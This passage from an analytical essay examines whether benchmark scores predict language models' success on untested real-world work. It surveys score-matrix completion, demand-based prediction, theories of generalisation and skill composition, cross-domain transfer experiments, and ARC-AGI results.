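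The three factors also improved the predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, and by slightly more on average than for the economic ones. The result therefore does not show that economic benchmarks measure something special, but one number seems to be too few to describe the battery as a whole. When Zhu predicted each economic benchmark, he left the other three in the data. He did not run the harder test of removing all four at once.

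### Filling the gaps in a large matrix

Zhu could use only configurations with all twelve scores, but most public results have gaps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which fill 23.3% of the matrix, and wrote a program called BenchPress to estimate the rest. It runs percentage scores backwards through the logistic curve, puts all the benchmarks on a common scale and predicts each score as

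x = m + a + b + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

Here m is the overall average, a is the model's distance from it, and b is the benchmark's. The numbers u₁ and u₂ describe the model's particular strengths, and v₁ and v₂ describe how much those strengths count towards the benchmark score. The program fits these four numbers to the known scores.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos call the matrix "effectively rank-2", meaning that two numbers per model and two per benchmark nearly reproduce it. Their best evidence is that a simpler method, without the terms a and b, predicted hidden scores most accurately with two numbers per model and per benchmark, and less accurately with more. They also found that two components explained over 90% of the variance in parts of the matrix with no missing scores, but one of these parts had 13 benchmarks and only six models. The first component follows general strength. The second separates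 long-context and coding benchmarks from agentic search and competition mathematics.

With half of each model's scores hidden, BenchPress predicted the missing scores with a median error of 4.6 points. Using the benchmark's average as the basis for a guess gave an error of about 10 points, and also adjusting for the model's overall strength reduced it to about 8. A model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses therefore helps to predict its missing scores. On an enlarged matrix from August 2026, BenchPress's median error was 4.4 points. However, the scores of leading models often differ by less than the median error.

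A new model's scores are harder to predict because the program starts with none of them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this on 27 models, predicting each model's scores using only data on models released earlier and a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The fall is partly an artefact, because they count the known scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 25 scores and ten are known, the median of all 25 errors is only the third-smallest error among the 15 real predictions.

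BenchPress is unreliable for models with unusual score profiles. Its errors grew when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every model whose scores correlated at 0.95 or more with those of the target model. Removing other models from the same developer had no clear effect, so a model with similar scores improves the prediction, whoever made it. Model B in the invented matrix has no similar model, which is why its office-work score was hard to predict. A model trained in a new way may also lack one, and buyers often most want to know such a model's results in advance.

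Errors also grew when the researchers removed benchmarks that correlated strongly with the target, but not detectably when they removed benchmarks in the target's category, such as mathematics. A high correlation can also arise by chance when few models have taken both tests. GDPval, the benchmark of professional tasks, correlates at 0.99 with a benchmark of web searching, but only five models have scores on both. With five models, two unrelated tests will show a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, about 7% of the time, so a search through dozens of candidates will usually find at least one correlation that high.

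Information from outside the matrix may improve predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had GPT-5.5 predict a model's scores from the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points when the names of models and benchmarks were hidden, almost the same as BenchPress's, and 3.5 points when the names were visible. The improvement may have come from information about what the benchmarks require, or from published scores that GPT-5.5 had memorised.

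### Earlier and alternative ways of predicting a benchmark

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed a well-known predecessor to BenchPress, observational scaling laws, in 2024. Ordinary scaling laws predict performance from the computation used in training, which usually requires training a series of models. Ruan and colleagues instead took existing models and condensed their scores on a fixed set of standard benchmarks into a few components. For each target task, including agentic tasks, they fitted a curve that predicts performance from these components. They could fit the curve on weaker models and use it to predict the performance of stronger ones.

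This method needs nearly complete data on the standard benchmarks. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos adapted it to their incomplete matrix, its median error was 5.9 points, compared with 4.6 for BenchPress. They consider this method better suited than BenchPress to predicting a model stronger than any in the data.

Kearns argues that observational scaling laws do not account for measurement error, so their components partly reflect quirks of the benchmarks used to fit them. His structured capabilities model accounts for both this error and the size of the language model. He reports that it predicted results on benchmarks outside the fitted set better than observational scaling laws did. But a statistical model can predict well without being right about causes, so this result does not settle whether size causes the general factor.

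All these methods need some models' scores on the benchmark they predict. Zhu fitted the formula for GDPval to the GDPval scores of about 77 configurations at a time, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with scores for at least eight models. The methods can fill gaps in a column that already has entries, but not the blank column for running a café, because without any results there is no way to work out how much weight to give each of the other tests.

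### Rankings carry over better than scores

Some users only need to know which model is better. Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled the gaps in each benchmark's results with predictions, which put 84% of the affected pairs of models in the right order, and 92% of those at least five points apart.

Rankings have also held up better than scores in image recognition. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt argues that a benchmark's lasting scientific product is its ranking of models. Classifiers lost accuracy on the new pictures in the ImageNet replication but kept their order. In 2024, Salaudeen and Hardt introduced ImageNot, a data set as large as ImageNet but with content chosen to be very different. They trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same as on ImageNet. This would make sense if changing the data made the task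 harder for every design by a similar amount.

In that experiment, each design learned from ImageNot's own training examples before the test. The finding therefore applies to model designs and may not hold for finished models used as released. Language models rank differently on different benchmarks, but their rankings agree much more when every model gets the same fine-tuning for each test. A café owner buys a finished model, whose training may not suit her café.

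### Predicting success from what a question requires

One way to predict results on a new test is to describe its questions instead of correlating its scores. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each rating one kind of demand in a question from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. The amount of work matters because ten easy sums marked as one question are harder to get right than one sum.

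For example, in one classic puzzle, someone moves a marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to predict where she will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ratings.

They then tested 15 language models on these questions and scored each model on every ability. To measure logical reasoning at level 3, for example, they used questions that rate 3 for logical reasoning and no more than 3 for anything else, so that failures were less likely to be caused by a different demand. They plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand, and its ability score is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Unlike a factor score, this number does not depend on which other models are in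 the sample.

They trained a random forest for each model to estimate its chance of success on a single question. The forest uses the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text, and with a forest that used word embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the words. The table shows how well each predictor separates successes from failures, measured by AUC. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does using the model's average score for every question.

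| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | Tasks left out | Benchmarks left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings and the fine-tuned model had almost the same AUC, but the ratings' probabilities differed from actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with 4 for the fine-tuned model. On benchmarks left out, the ratings had a higher AUC, and the average differences were about 4 points for the ratings and about 12 for the fine-tuned model.

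The predictions still get worse on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the data contain too few combinations of demands and too few questions that the best models get wrong. Both problems will be greater for today's models, which are much stronger than those in the study.

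*Nature* published a later version in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Microsoft's article about that version, *ADeLe*, reports that predictions for models such as GPT-4o were about 88% accurate on new tasks. The closest figure in the 2025 version is GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88, which is for familiar tasks and is not a percentage of correct predictions. Accuracy percentages also need to be compared with a baseline. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time.

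### Why demand ratings come closer to an explanation

If two benchmarks correlate at 0.8, a forecaster can use one to predict the other without knowing why they are related. Demand ratings also give a reason for the prediction. Suppose a model's scores for four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because it has too little of the second ability, and it should succeed if someone rewrites the question to demand less of it. Both claims can be tested. Because the ratings come from reading the question, they also provide a measure of task similarity that does not depend on the scores, which a theory of generalisation needs and a score matrix lacks.

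They can also explain results that look contradictory. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the second demands much more. Many benchmarks also require abilities they are not meant to test. For example, a set of civil service exam questions is presented as a test of logical reasoning, but it also places considerable demands on most of the other abilities.

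Zhou and colleagues call their explanations causal, but they have not shown this by experiment. They rated existing questions, in which several demands often rise together, so a failure that seems to come from weak logic may have another cause. A direct test would change one demand, hold the others fixed, and check whether success falls as the model's profile predicts. The accuracy figures in the table come from the random forests, which can use any pattern in the ratings, rather than from a simple comparison of abilities with demands. The figures are therefore better evidence that the ratings contain useful information than that each ability score is correct.

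Unlike BenchPress, this method could make a prediction about running a café before any model had tried it, because someone could rate the demands of the work. But the rubrics apply to separate questions, and few tasks in the battery require a model to act over many steps. Running a café involves a long series of connected decisions, and the study does not show how to combine the ratings of those decisions into a prediction about the whole.

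### From other benchmarks to real work

In all these studies, researchers predicted benchmark results from other benchmark results. A battery can predict another test partly because the tests share features that real work may lack, such as clear instructions and a definite end. Showing that a battery predicts real work requires an external criterion, a measure of success that does not come from a benchmark, such as a business's profit or the number of a model's reports that a client accepts. Zhu acknowledges that both his tests stay within one leaderboard and leave this question open.

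Some studies have gone part of the way towards testing benchmarks against an external criterion. Zhu describes work by Wan and colleagues (2026), who wrote benchmarks for particular occupations and checked whether these predicted GDPval scores better than general benchmarks did. Across ten models, the occupational benchmarks predicted the scores as well or better in most comparisons. GDPval's tasks come from professional work, but it is still a benchmark. MixEval, built in 2024 from questions that resemble real web queries, correlated at 0.96 with Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. These votes are closer to an external criterion, but they measure which answer people prefer in a short conversation, not whether a long piece of work succeeded.

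A high correlation across a whole leaderboard can also exaggerate how much a battery helps a buyer. An index might correlate at 0.9 with the quality of real work across all models, but the buyer is probably considering only the best few. If index scores vary a quarter as much among those few, and the relation is otherwise the same, the correlation drops to about 0.46. In Zhu's data, release timing and size alone explained 46% of the variance on economic benchmarks, so part of any battery's success comes from telling new models from old ones. A useful external study would compare models released at about the same time.

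Such a test would also need many models. If ten models each ran a café for several months and their profits correlated at 0.7 with their index scores, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation would run from about 0.13 to 0.92.

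## Theories of when a skill carries over to a new task

Even if ten models ran cafés for several months, the results would apply only to cafés. A forecaster needs a theory of generalisation to predict success at work that no model has tried. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) compares mathematical theories of deep learning by what each one controls, what it assumes and what it leaves out. A theory that predicts results on untested tasks needs relevant facts, a measure of the distance between tasks that does not come from the scores, a mechanism by which training on some tasks affects success on others, and a result that would refute it. Burnham's observation that GDPval's tasks are self-contained, for example, is a relevant fact, but nobody could use it to calculate how much worse a model would do at running a café.

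### New cases from the same source

Classical learning theory compares a model's error on its training cases with its error on new cases from the same source. For a model chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality already limits the difference. But training picks a model because it fits the training cases, so the limit has to hold for every model that training could have picked. If there are |H| possible models and n independent training cases, then with 95% probability

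test error ≤ training error + √((ln |H| + ln 20) / 2n)

A model with a billion 16-bit parameters can take 2 to the power of 16 billion forms, so ln |H| is about 11 billion. With a billion training documents, the square root is about 2.3, so the formula guarantees only that the error is at most 230 percentage points above the training error. Mathematicians call this bound vacuous because it holds for any model.

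The bound improves if the finished model has a short description. If 10 million bits were enough, the square root would be about 0.06. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues used this idea to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. They trained models of nearly a billion parameters in a restricted way that made them very compressible, but models compressed this much wrote poor text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Kuang and Amos needed less compression because they counted word fragments as data instead of documents, and there are far more fragments than documents. Their bounds cover models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which people use in practice.

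These results are good evidence that language models learn regularities and do not just memorise their training text. But they are about predicting new text from the same source. This theory assumes that the distance between tasks is zero, so it has no measure of that distance and predicts no pattern in a score matrix whose tests differ from the training text.

### Cases from a different source

In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a bound that does include a distance. For a model trained on one source of cases and used on another, the target,

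target error ≤ source error + D + λ

Two models may disagree at different rates on source cases and on target cases. The divergence D is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of the possible models. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any one of these models could achieve.

The proof compares the trained model with the ideal model, the one that achieves λ. On a target case, the trained model can be wrong only if the ideal model is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher on target cases than on source cases. On a source case, they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The trained model's target error is therefore at most the sum of its source error, the ideal model's errors on source and target cases (which add up to λ), and D. If the source error is 0.05, D is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, the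 target error is at most 0.35.

For a language model, D is likely to be close to its maximum of 1. Suppose the source is exam questions and the target is café decisions. The possible models include one that does both well and one that gives the same exam answers but gets every café decision wrong. These two never disagree on the source and always disagree on the target, so D is 1 and the bound places no limit on the target error. Restricting the range of possible models would lower D, but it could raise λ, because the remaining models might not include one that does both tasks well.

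The terms are also hard to estimate. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that finding D requires a search over all pairs of models, and that the bound is practical only if each case has one fixed correct answer. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), measuring λ usually requires at least some target cases with known answers. A café owner would therefore need results from the café to calculate the bound. She would also need to know the source, which for a language model is its training data.

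Ben-David's bound comes closer than the classical one to meeting the requirements, because it includes a measure of distance and explains how errors can arise. It is a theorem, so no test score could refute it, although results could refute someone's estimates of D and λ. It also gives only an upper limit on a model's error, so a high bound does not predict failure.

If several models had the same training source and the same range of possible forms, D and λ would depend only on the target task. Each model's error bound on each test would then be a number for the model plus a number for the test. If real errors stayed close to their bounds, a single factor, the models' error on their training source, would dominate the score matrix.

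### Competence at combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, take scaling laws as given and work out what they imply about skills. Scaling laws are observed regularities in how a model's prediction error falls as developers add parameters and data. Some error is unavoidable because people can continue a text in many ways. The rest, called excess error, roughly halves each time parameters and data both grow tenfold.

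One theory holds that understanding a piece of text takes a random mixture of several skills. If councillors refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", working out who "they" are takes some grammar, an understanding of causes and some knowledge of demonstrations. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model has understood each text, and the theory assumes that mistakes on these questions closely track excess error.

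A model with few mistakes must then have most of the skills. Suppose each text needs eight skills and a model completely lacks a tenth of all skills. It would have every skill it needs for only 0.9⁸ = 43% of texts, so a model that fails on only 10% of texts cannot lack that many skills. For partial weaknesses, Arora and Goyal use a more careful argument based on random graph theory. If all skills are equally common and the model fails on 10% of texts, their formula guarantees that at least 80% of skills have a failure rate of 31% or less. If the model fails on 5% of texts, that limit falls to 16%.

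The argument extends to pairs of skills if the texts are joined two at a time. A model that fails on 5% of single texts fails on at most 10% of joined texts. Each joined text needs sixteen skills, which make eight random pairs. The earlier calculation then applies to pairs, so at least 80% of pairs have a failure rate of 31% or less. A tenfold increase in scale therefore brings pairs of skills to the level that single skills had before. Another tenfold increase does the same for groups of four, and a third does so for groups of eight.

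No training set could contain most combinations of eight skills, because 10,000 skills form about 2.5 × 10²⁷ different groups of eight. In Arora and Goyal's example, a model is good at single skills after training on 10 billion word fragments, so three tenfold increases bring the total to 10 trillion. Even if every fragment completed a new group of eight, the model would have seen fewer than one in 100 trillion of these groups, yet the theory predicts that it would be competent at most of them.

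The variables in Arora and Goyal's theory are the excess error and the number of skills in a text, and the number of skills a task combines serves as a rough measure of distance. An experiment could refute the theory, for example by showing that pairs of skills do not catch up when the excess error is halved. But the theory does not explain how training produces the skills, and it guarantees competence only on text from the training distribution. Because the argument joins separate texts, the two skills in a pair may also belong to different texts. Success then means doing two things one after the other, which can be much easier than using the result of one to do the other.

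*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) illustrates the difference with two small Qwen models that learned several skills separately, as trained blocks inserted into the prompt. Both models scored 100% on every skill alone, and filler text between a skill and the question usually did little harm. But when a task needed two skills together, median accuracy was 0.3% for the smaller model and 0% for the larger. This suggests that mixing skills during training is essential, though it does not refute Arora and Goyal, whose theory is about skills that occur in random mixtures throughout training.

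Later work has tried to predict which skills a model should be able to combine. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) proposes that a model can combine two skills if it has learned their prerequisites and the skills have occurred together often enough in training, through different pairs of concepts. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) represents a task as a diagram showing which steps depend on the results of others. It distinguishes tasks that repeat one skill, tasks that chain different skills, and tasks whose steps branch and merge. Either idea could be used to measure the distance between tasks without relying on test scores, though the first requires access to the training data.

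Arora and Goyal's theory predicts that a score matrix will have one dominant factor, driven by excess error. As excess error falls, scores should rise first on tests that need few skills at once and later on tests that need many. Smaller factors are also possible because texts come in clusters, such as science or coding, and the theory does not predict how fast the error falls in each cluster.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

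Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, try to explain the scaling laws themselves. They suppose that what a model learns comes in indivisible units, which they call quanta, such as a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. A model has either learned a unit or not. It learns the most useful units first, and their usefulness follows a power law. The k-th unit helps to predict a share of the training text proportional to

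k^−(α+1)

A model that has learned the first n units still makes errors where later units are needed. Adding up the error from each missing unit gives an excess error proportional to n^−α, so the average error falls smoothly even though the model learns each unit suddenly. If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, a model with ten times the parameters learns ten times as many units.

Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 in Pythia, a family of open models. With that value, the 1,000th unit is useful about one twelfth as often as the 100th. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each unit, it needs about twelve times as much data to learn the 1,000th as the 100th. A forecaster could therefore measure a task's distance by the frequency of the rarest unit the task needs.

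The theory worked well on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether the sum of three particular binary digits was odd or even. The researchers made some subtasks much more common than others. Networks learned each one suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average error fell smoothly.

The evidence from real language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 correct predictions by a very small Pythia model and grouped those that seemed to use the same internal parts. If the groups correspond to units, their sizes should fall off with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result fits the theory but would fit many others too. Most individual predictions improved gradually or in several steps as models grew. Michaud and colleagues suggest that such predictions depend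 on several units, but acknowledge that learning may be continuous.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) objects that theories of this kind assume a power law in the data without explaining where it comes from. Michaud and colleagues' theory also predicts that error falls more slowly with training steps than with parameters, but *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast error falls with training steps. An alternative theory, in which models learn skills one after another like falling dominoes, predicts that error falls at the same rate with both. This agrees better with published results, although the theory fails in other respects.

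In the simplest form of the discrete-skills theory, all models learn the same units in the same order. A stronger model has learned every unit that a weaker one has, so it can answer every question the weaker one can. The theory therefore predicts a score matrix shaped like a staircase, in which one number per model, the number of units learned, would determine every score. Apart from their fixed order, the units resemble the components in Thomson's sampling explanation. Models trained on different mixtures of data would learn the units in somewhat different orders, which would add smaller factors.

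### Whether models learn skills in the same order

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested the prediction that different models learn skills in the same order. They gave 91 tasks to copies of open models saved at different stages of pretraining. Of these tasks, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 combined simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They recorded when each model's accuracy on each task first passed 80%.

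The order was similar in all 45 pairs of models, with rank correlations from 0.64 to 0.93 and an average of 0.81. Even two models trained on very different data, one on mostly code and the other on mostly ordinary language, had a correlation of 0.87. This supports the staircase, at least for simple tasks. But the agreement was much weaker when the researchers recorded the point at which each model reached a given fraction of its own best score. They argue that this measure is misleading because a weak model can reach that fraction without being able to do the task.

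In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a combined task no earlier than its parts. If the order were random and there were no ties, they would learn a combined task with two parts after both parts only a third of the time. The exceptions matter because a model that learns a combined task before its parts may be using some other method.

Michaud and colleagues' original theory treats units as independent, but some skills may be almost impossible to learn without others. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to find whether the sum of sixteen digits was odd or even. Of the 40 networks whose training data also included four easier tasks, each covering four of the digits, 27 learned the full task, compared with none of the 40 trained on the full task alone. Broad training can therefore help a network learn a narrow task by teaching it the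 simpler skills that the task builds on, though the researchers stress that their task is contrived and that specialised training is enough in many fields.

Liu and colleagues also tried something close to a measure of task distance. They treated two tasks as similar if a model's internal activity was similar when it did each one correctly. They then predicted how accuracy on a combined task would change during training, using only the results on other tasks. The predictions were off by about 11 percentage points on average. The error rose to 24 points when the predictions used only simple tasks, so a model's accuracy on the component tasks was not enough to predict its accuracy on the combined task.

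This measure does not come from scores, but it is available only for tasks the model can already do at least sometimes. The researchers also left out tasks on which accuracy barely changed, most of which the models never learned. Their method can therefore help predict when a model will learn a task, but they have not shown that it can predict whether the model will learn the task at all.

### Breadth through coverage

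A very different view is that models seem general because developers keep adding tasks to the training data. An Epoch AI essay describes this as a contingent world. It quotes Steve Newman, who asks how far a developer can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution", meaning in the training data. The essay's author doubts that there is any limit in principle and expects broad improvement to continue as long as the investment does.

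*Does "generalization" generalize?*, a blog post by shash42, explains why covering more kinds of task in training can raise scores so much. A developer who wants a higher score no longer needs the test questions, because a description of the kind of task is enough to create training data for it. Models can help by converting existing material into the required form. But the number of kinds of task that someone could describe grows very quickly, because tasks can be combined and people think of new uses whenever models improve. For example, 1,000 basic kinds can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

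The theory's mechanism is clear, and its strict form predicts that a new model will do no better than an old one on a task unlike anything in training. Models have improved at puzzles from a secret game, which counts against this prediction unless their training included something similar. shash42 holds the more moderate view that generalisation is a matter of degree, with success depending on how far a task is from the training data and how heavily developers trained the model on similar material. Models do well on many unfamiliar requests, especially in coding, if these combine things they have seen.

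The moderate view is more plausible but hard to refute, because nobody has specified how to measure the distance between a task and the training data. A supporter can explain any success by saying that the task was close and any failure by saying that it was far away.

Coverage is a form of the parallel-improvement explanation, so it predicts the same score matrix: a dominant factor, smaller factors for the fields each developer favours, and low scores for all models on neglected tasks.

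### One score matrix, three explanations

The following invented results, in per cent, are compatible with all three theories of how language models acquire skills.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Medium model | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Large model | 80 | 60 | 40 |

If each test has the same ten kinds of question in equal numbers, and a model always succeeds or always fails on a given kind, then every pair of tests correlates at 1, so one factor explains all the variance.

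According to the skill-combination theory, the small model can combine up to two skills, the medium model four and the large model eight. Test 1 has six kinds of question that need at most two skills, one that needs three or four, one that needs five to eight, and two that need more than eight. The other tests have fewer of the easy kinds.

In the discrete-skills theory, the models have learned 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 units. Six kinds of question on Test 1 need only the first 1,000 units, a seventh needs the next 1,000, and so on.

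According to the coverage view, the small model's training data included six kinds of question from Test 1, four from Test 2 and two from Test 3. For each later model, the developer added one more kind from each test.

Factor analysis cannot distinguish these explanations because it uses only the scores, which are identical. Real theories allow for exceptions and noise, so it is even easier to fit several of them to the same results.

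A fourth test could distinguish the theories better if, for example, each question required three skills that are each common in the training data but never occur together there.

| Theory | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill combination | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Discrete skills, if combining them takes no extra unit | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Strict coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

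The discrete-skills theory does not specify whether combining the three skills takes an extra unit that is rare in the training data. If such a unit is needed, the prediction in the discrete-skills row changes from success to failure for all three models. Anyone using the theory would have to decide this before seeing the scores. To write the questions, a researcher would also need models whose training data is public, so they could check which combinations the data contained.

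## Experiments on whether skills carry over

To find out which skills carry over, researchers can train a model in one subject and test it in others, alter a familiar question, or set a task that is unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data.

### Training in one subject and testing in others

Most of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and short programs. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models before and after this training, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, coding and knowledge-based fields such as law, medicine and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects a model had practised and fell by 3.19 points in the others. One coding model gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 in other subjects.

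These models differed in more than the subjects they were trained on, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one model with 1.5 billion parameters, one on mathematics, one on coding and one on the knowledge-based fields. Each copy was trained on 40,000 problems, using the same method and settings. Training on either mathematics or coding improved the other, but did not help with the knowledge-based fields. Training on those fields did help with mathematics and coding, though it carried over poorly from one knowledge-based field to another.

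This pattern fits poorly with two of the explanations of the general factor. If developers improve entirely separate abilities in parallel, practice in mathematics should not help with coding. If a single ability drives every score, practice that raises it enough to improve coding should also improve legal reasoning. Thomson's shared components fit better, since mathematics and coding could have many components in common. But reinforcement learning can also damage a model's existing skills, so the copy trained in mathematics may have gained something useful for law and lost something else, leaving its legal reasoning score about the same.

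Hu and colleagues think skills carry over when two tasks need similar patterns of reasoning. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) suggests instead that reinforcement learning in any subject may bring out what a model already knows from pretraining. Models improved at mathematics, coding and science after training in other subjects, but they improved at logic puzzles, tables and simulation (working out what a procedure will produce) mainly after training on those tasks. Pretraining data contain far more of the first three subjects than of the others.

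Logic puzzles help separate these explanations, because they require strict deduction, as mathematics does, but are rarer in pretraining data. If similarity were enough, training on mathematics should improve performance on them. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that this training made larger models worse at logic puzzles and improved coding and science only marginally. Similarity still seems to matter. In *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026), training on tables raised accuracy on simulation by 14.6 points, while the same amount of training on mathematics raised it by 5.0. Both results are for simulation, so its share of the pretraining data cannot explain the difference.

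Transfer also depends on direction. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models in four subjects and calculated a guaranteed accuracy for each model in the other three. Nine of the twelve guarantees were better than the original model's. Mathematics was the most useful subject to train on and the hardest to improve by training on another subject. Actual accuracies may not follow the same pattern as the guarantees. If they do, a theory of generalisation cannot represent transfer as an ordinary distance between tasks, because that distance is the same in both directions.

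The training method affects how well skills carry over, even when the subjects stay the same. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes small models that first imitated worked examples and then practised by reinforcement learning. Their gains on four other mathematics benchmarks came in the second stage. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning on mathematics damaged other skills less than imitation did, but improved them only slightly.

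Gains from reinforcement learning can be narrow too. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that gains from a standard method did not carry over even from one coding benchmark to another, while methods that concentrated on failed attempts kept some of their gains. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents improved more on unfamiliar work when their practice environments gave them more information to process and required more planning. Knowing only the subjects of the training and the test would not be enough to predict any of these differences.

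Some of the best recent evidence for transfer comes from coding agents. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) compared a model's scores on six outside benchmarks before and after one course of reinforcement learning. Four of the benchmarks appeared after the researchers had collected their training data. Scores rose on all six, by 4.7 to 20.0 points.

The 20-point gain is less impressive than it looks, because it means the model completed five of 20 long software projects instead of one. If it kept its earlier success, four results changed, and even if training had no real effect, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. The gains on all six benchmarks are less likely to be due to chance, even though three of the benchmarks are versions of Terminal-Bench. They show that training on some coding tasks can help with others, including projects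 much longer than those in training, but they don't show any effect outside software.

### Changing familiar questions

A model that has learned how to solve a type of problem should still succeed when the names and numbers change. To test this, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) rewrote questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to create GSM-Symbolic. Changing names and numbers lowered models' accuracy by 1 to 9 points, though some of that drop may reflect harder arithmetic. Adding a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65 points, and by 17 points for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

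GPT-4 had similar trouble with logic. Its accuracy on one type of problem fell from over 95% to about 40% when researchers added irrelevant rules and changed the order of the premises. Its results also varied across five versions of a test that uses stories to check whether the reader can tell what a character falsely believes. It was right almost every time on some versions and never on two.

In these cases the researchers did not know what the models had been trained on. Honghua Zhang and colleagues (2023) avoided that problem by training BERT, an early language model, on logic problems they generated themselves. BERT was almost perfect on new problems from the same random procedure. Zhang's team then tested it on problems from a second procedure, which covered the same range but picked problems in a slightly different way. Accuracy dropped, and on the harder problems it was close to chance.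 The first procedure had left statistical patterns in its problems, and BERT had used these instead of deduction.

By early 2025, sceptics had used results like these to argue that language models learn surface regularities that work on familiar tests and fail elsewhere, so benchmark scores are poor evidence of general competence. They compared this with coaching for intelligence tests, which raises people's scores but makes them worse predictors of performance on other tasks. They also expected little improvement from reasoning models, because training a model to write out steps does not ensure that it learns the structure of a problem.

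The smaller loss for o1-preview was early evidence against that last prediction, though 17 points is still a large drop from adding an irrelevant remark. The ARC-AGI series has since tested models more directly, by requiring them to work out the structure of problems they have not seen.

### Puzzles and games designed to be new

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and he devised the ARC-AGI series to test it. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions.

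At first, results from the games seemed to confirm the sceptics' view. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In replays, models misidentified the games as Tetris, Frogger and other familiar games. In one game, Opus finished the first level with a wrong theory of what a click did, then applied the same theory to the second level, where it failed.

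Scores then rose very quickly, as these figures from ARC Prize's *Results* show.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
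| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

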